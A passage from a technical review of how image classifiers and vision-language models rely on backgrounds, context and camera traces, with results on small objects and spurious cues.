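| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
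| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1 billion, filtered for quality | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | 88.6% | 80.5% | 8.1 |

Larger networks and better-filtered data went with smaller drops in accuracy from easy to hard pictures, but more data alone did not. Measuring the drop in percentage points, however, makes larger networks look better than they are. ViT-B/16 got 27% of easy pictures and 47% of hard ones wrong, while the far larger ViT-bigG/14 got 12% and 23% wrong. The hard backgrounds therefore multiplied the error rate by about 1.7 for the smaller network and 1.9 for the larger one. Wang and colleagues corrected for overall accuracy in a different way and report that larger networks still had an advantage.

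They also found that ImageNet-trained networks were more robust than CLIP on these photographs. The comparison is unfair to CLIP because the photographs have backgrounds on which a CLIP model failed. The result is reversed for the spurious cues that Neuhaus and colleagues found with ImageNet classifiers. *From What to How* (2025) included 50 of those cues in a test and found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers, with larger CLIP models doing better. Training on web data seems to have replaced some of ImageNet's shortcuts with others.

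The background may not explain the whole drop on CounterAnimal. A vulture in a tree, for example, has folded wings and looks different from one in flight. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with OCCAM, a method that masks the surroundings before classifying the object. Two of the models still had gaps of around 10% and 6% between easy and hard photographs. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drop mainly to viewpoint, the scale of the animal and confusion between similar species.

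CounterAnimal also can't show what happens with small animals. Wang and colleagues discarded photographs in which the animal didn't fill most of the frame.

### Asking whether an object is there

A vision-language model can be asked directly whether a picture contains a fire hydrant. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, used such questions to measure how far the answer depends on the street around it:

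1. GPT-4 suggests up to 32 things that often appear with the object, such as a road for a fire hydrant.
2. An object detector ranks photographs by how clearly each suggested cue appears in them.
3. For each cue, the model answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about the 50 or 100 photographs at either end of the ranking.
4. The cue with the largest difference in "yes" answers between the two ends becomes the cue for that object.

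The procedure runs once on photographs that contain the object and once on photographs that don't. The table shows the share of "yes" answers with the cue and then without it. COCO is a collection of everyday scenes.

| Model | Object present, Hard ImageNet | Object present, COCO | Object absent, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 99.3% / 93.4% | 95.3% / 80.1% | 13.5% / 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 98.0% / 88.2% | 96.9% / 86.4% | 6.8% / 0.3% |
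| Llama 3.2 | 93.1% / 78.1% | 95.0% / 80.0% | 18.1% / 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 96.0% / 82.8% | 95.6% / 79.6% | 21.8% / 2.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% / 82.4% | 88.0% / 67.6% | 11.2% / 1.4% |

Qwen3.5, from February 2026, is the newest of the five models. It gave the fewest false alarms on COCO, but the cue still made them over twenty times as frequent.

The false alarms are the more convincing result. Photographs that contain the object but not the cue may simply be harder, but this can't explain false alarms, which occur when the object is absent. COCO's annotators may have missed objects in some photographs, although Hosseini and colleagues left out three categories where this happened often. Choosing the cue with the largest gap exaggerates the effect somewhat, but a comparison with random rankings indicated that the gaps were larger than chance would produce.

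When the image tokens covering the object in Hard ImageNet pictures were removed, Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 50% of the pictures with the strongest spurious cues and 37% of those with the weakest. The difference between the two figures is better evidence that the model relies on these cues than either figure alone, because the missing tokens may have revealed the object's outline.

Telling the models to concentrate on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds increased false alarms in the presence of the cue, from 9.5% to 16.4% for Qwen2-VL and from 12.5% to 24.6% for LLaVA. Asking for a description of the picture first reduced the rates to 4.0% and 5.6%, but the models then missed more objects that appeared without their usual cue. The instruction's failure seems to conflict with Qwen3-VL's improvement on Waterbirds. An instruction may help there because it can clarify the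 ambiguous term "waterbird", whereas "fire hydrant" needs no clarification.

Part of the bias arises before the language model receives the picture. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the image encoder's features for Hard ImageNet and found an average gap of about six points, similar to Qwen2-VL's. But they averaged the features over all patches, which dilutes those of small objects. The language model receives each patch's features separately, so it may have information about the object that these classifiers lacked.

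### Small objects without their surroundings

Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, provide the clearest results on object size in large pretrained encoders. They tested object retrieval, which means searching a collection for the object most similar to a given one. An encoder processes a photograph, and the average of its features over the object's mask becomes the object's descriptor. The search covers about 845,000 objects in other COCO photographs and succeeds if the closest match belongs to the same category. The researchers then painted everything outside the object grey and repeated the search, still averaging over the same mask:

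retention = accuracy with only the object visible / accuracy with the whole photograph visible

Retention would be 100% if the features inside the mask depended only on the object. Across all object sizes, it ranged from 28% to 67% for the ten encoders. The table divides the objects into thirds by area.

| Encoder | Smallest third | Middle third | Largest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G, trained without labels | 30% | 67% | 98% |
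| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional, trained on labels | 24% | 61% | 92% |
| SigLIP2-L, trained on captions | 18% | 37% | 84% |
| EVA-02-MIM, trained to fill in hidden patches | 4% | 9% | 54% |
| Average of all ten | 20% | 42% | 80% |

Across the ten encoders, retention was 4% to 33% for the smallest objects and 47% to 98% for the largest. The 33% comes from an encoder whose accuracy was only 24.1% with the whole photograph, so its ratio is unreliable. The next highest retention for the smallest objects was 30%.

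The results confirm that an object's cells or patches also carry information about its surroundings, as the calculation of receptive fields suggested. But the grey paint contributed to the low retention too, along with the missing scene. When a search failed, the descriptor was usually closer to objects on plain backgrounds than to its own category, so the paint had entered the features. This effect is probably worse for small objects, because grey fills most of the picture. Other fills, such as a blurred background, left the ranking of the encoders almost unchanged and shifted retention by about five points on average. The size effect is therefore real for this kind of masking, but it reflects both the loss of a helpful background and the harm from an artificial one.

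Meivar and Avidan reduced the descriptor's dependence on context by training a small additional network to keep the descriptor stable as they removed the context. On INSTRE, a test of finding the same object in different photographs, this raised the average precision of full-photograph searches by 3.6 to 11.9 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on matching pairs didn't produce the same gains.

### Backgrounds at increasing distance

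Moving an object to another real scene avoids the problem with grey paint. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, did this with ImageNet objects and 1,137 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. They ranked the pairings by how different the pasted object's category is from the background's original one. In a trained classifier, the last layer has a list of weights for each category, and similar categories have similar lists. The distance between categories i and j is

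distance = 1 − cosine similarity of the weights for i and j

averaged, after rescaling, over ten ImageNet classifiers. A hen is close to other birds by this measure and far from a television.

For all 35 models, including CLIP, accuracy declined as the distance increased, and was 9 to 19 points lower on the most distant backgrounds than on the closest. The decline remained after the researchers controlled statistically for the object's size and position, so it isn't explained by small objects appearing on unrelated backgrounds. However, these controls don't show whether accuracy declines faster for small objects.

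The result depends partly on how one measures distance, since distances based on word meanings or on a dictionary-like hierarchy of categories gave differently shaped curves. It also depends on the background. Natural scenes mostly made distant objects harder to recognise, but some scenes with people or buildings made them easier to recognise.

Bersch and colleagues then tested whether ViT-B/16, an ImageNet-trained transformer, had missed the object or had detected it but still answered wrongly. They applied the final classifier to each patch separately. In some of the errors, the classifier predicted the right object from many patches. Using the patch predictions to re-rank the network's answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop the method. But most of the decline in accuracy with distance came from pictures in which few patches yielded the right object.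 Combining the patch predictions better could therefore correct some of these errors, but not most.

### How vision-language models locate objects

Schaumlöffel and colleagues studied where two families of vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5, get their evidence for an object. To exclude objects that the models could guess from the scene, they used only COCO objects that the models stopped reporting after an inpainting program had removed them. They then replaced the tokens covering each object with an average token. InternVL's accuracy at naming the object fell from 83% to 33%. For the two LLaVA models, accuracy fell from 58% to 19% and from 65% to 31%. Replacing the same number of random tokens lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

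The models had failed on the inpainted versions of these pictures, so the remaining correct answers probably came from information about the object that had spread into neighbouring tokens. Accuracy fell further, to between 11% and 21%, when the researchers also replaced a border two tokens wide. Background information also spreads into the object's tokens.

InternVL receives each picture as both a small overview and a set of enlarged tiles. Removing the object from the overview reduced the model's success at drawing a box around it by 65% for small objects and 26% for large ones. Removing it from the tiles reduced success by 54% for small objects but slightly improved it for large ones. Locating small objects thus depends on both views, and the tiles also help the model name them. The evidence for small objects is therefore fragile, but these results don't measure how often the background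 overrides it.

The background also affects naming differently in the two families. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) asked larger versions of both to pick an object's name from eight options. When they replaced the scene with grey, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 62% to 71%, while InternVL's fell from 91% to 76%. Each wrong option was an object typical of a different kind of scene, so a model could often find the answer from the scene alone. This may partly explain InternVL's higher score on intact pictures.

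### Traces of the camera

Some shortcuts come from how a picture was taken and saved rather than from its background. Cameras, their software and JPEG compression all leave faint patterns in the pixels. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that these traces are correlated with what the picture shows. In a large web collection, for example, photographs with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land.

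To test whether such correlations create a shortcut, they recompressed ImageNet's training pictures with 22 JPEG settings and matched each category to one setting. The more often pictures had their category's setting, the more strongly the trained ResNet-50's predictions depended on compression. Strong correlations also lowered accuracy on the original test pictures. They also trained CLIP-style models on three sets of 6.4 million web pictures in which the camera data had a weak, natural or strong correlation with the subject. The strongly correlated set consistently produced the most sensitive models.

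Masks and background swaps don't remove this cue, because the traces also cover the object. Blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey during training greatly reduced the sensitivity. But general alterations of this kind increased reliance on backgrounds in some earlier experiments, so a developer would need to test for both shortcuts.

### Current frontier models

The most recent models are better tested on small objects than on misleading backgrounds. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (2026) compared 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on tasks with small objects. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested newer models on 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. They gave the models each photograph whole, then as an overview with up to nine enlarged tiles.

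| Model | Whole photograph | With tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7% | 83.7% |

Much of the gain from tiles comes from how the companies' services handle large files. Claude's service shrinks them, so a car 20 pixels wide in a photograph of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels is about 6 pixels wide when it reaches the model. OpenAI's service rejected 215 of the photographs at its default setting, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 79.0% on the rest. But even on the 304 questions where Claude received the photograph at full size, tiles added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. Vohra and Xu believe that tiles also help because the object fills more of each picture.

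Vohra and Xu also looked at questions that a model got right with tiles but wrong with the whole photograph. With the whole photograph, the two Gemini models had given confident wrong answers to 43–48% of these questions, and the two Claude models to 5–9%. A confident answer about a detail that the model can't see must come from something else, and the rest of the scene is an obvious candidate. But Vohra and Xu didn't vary the scene, so their results can't show whether the answers came from it.

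There seems to be no published test of these models, or of the stronger ones from the same companies, on objects in misleading surroundings, so there is no direct evidence of how much they rely on the background when an object is small or off-centre. The pictures in Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, with a neutral background added, would be a good starting point for such a test.
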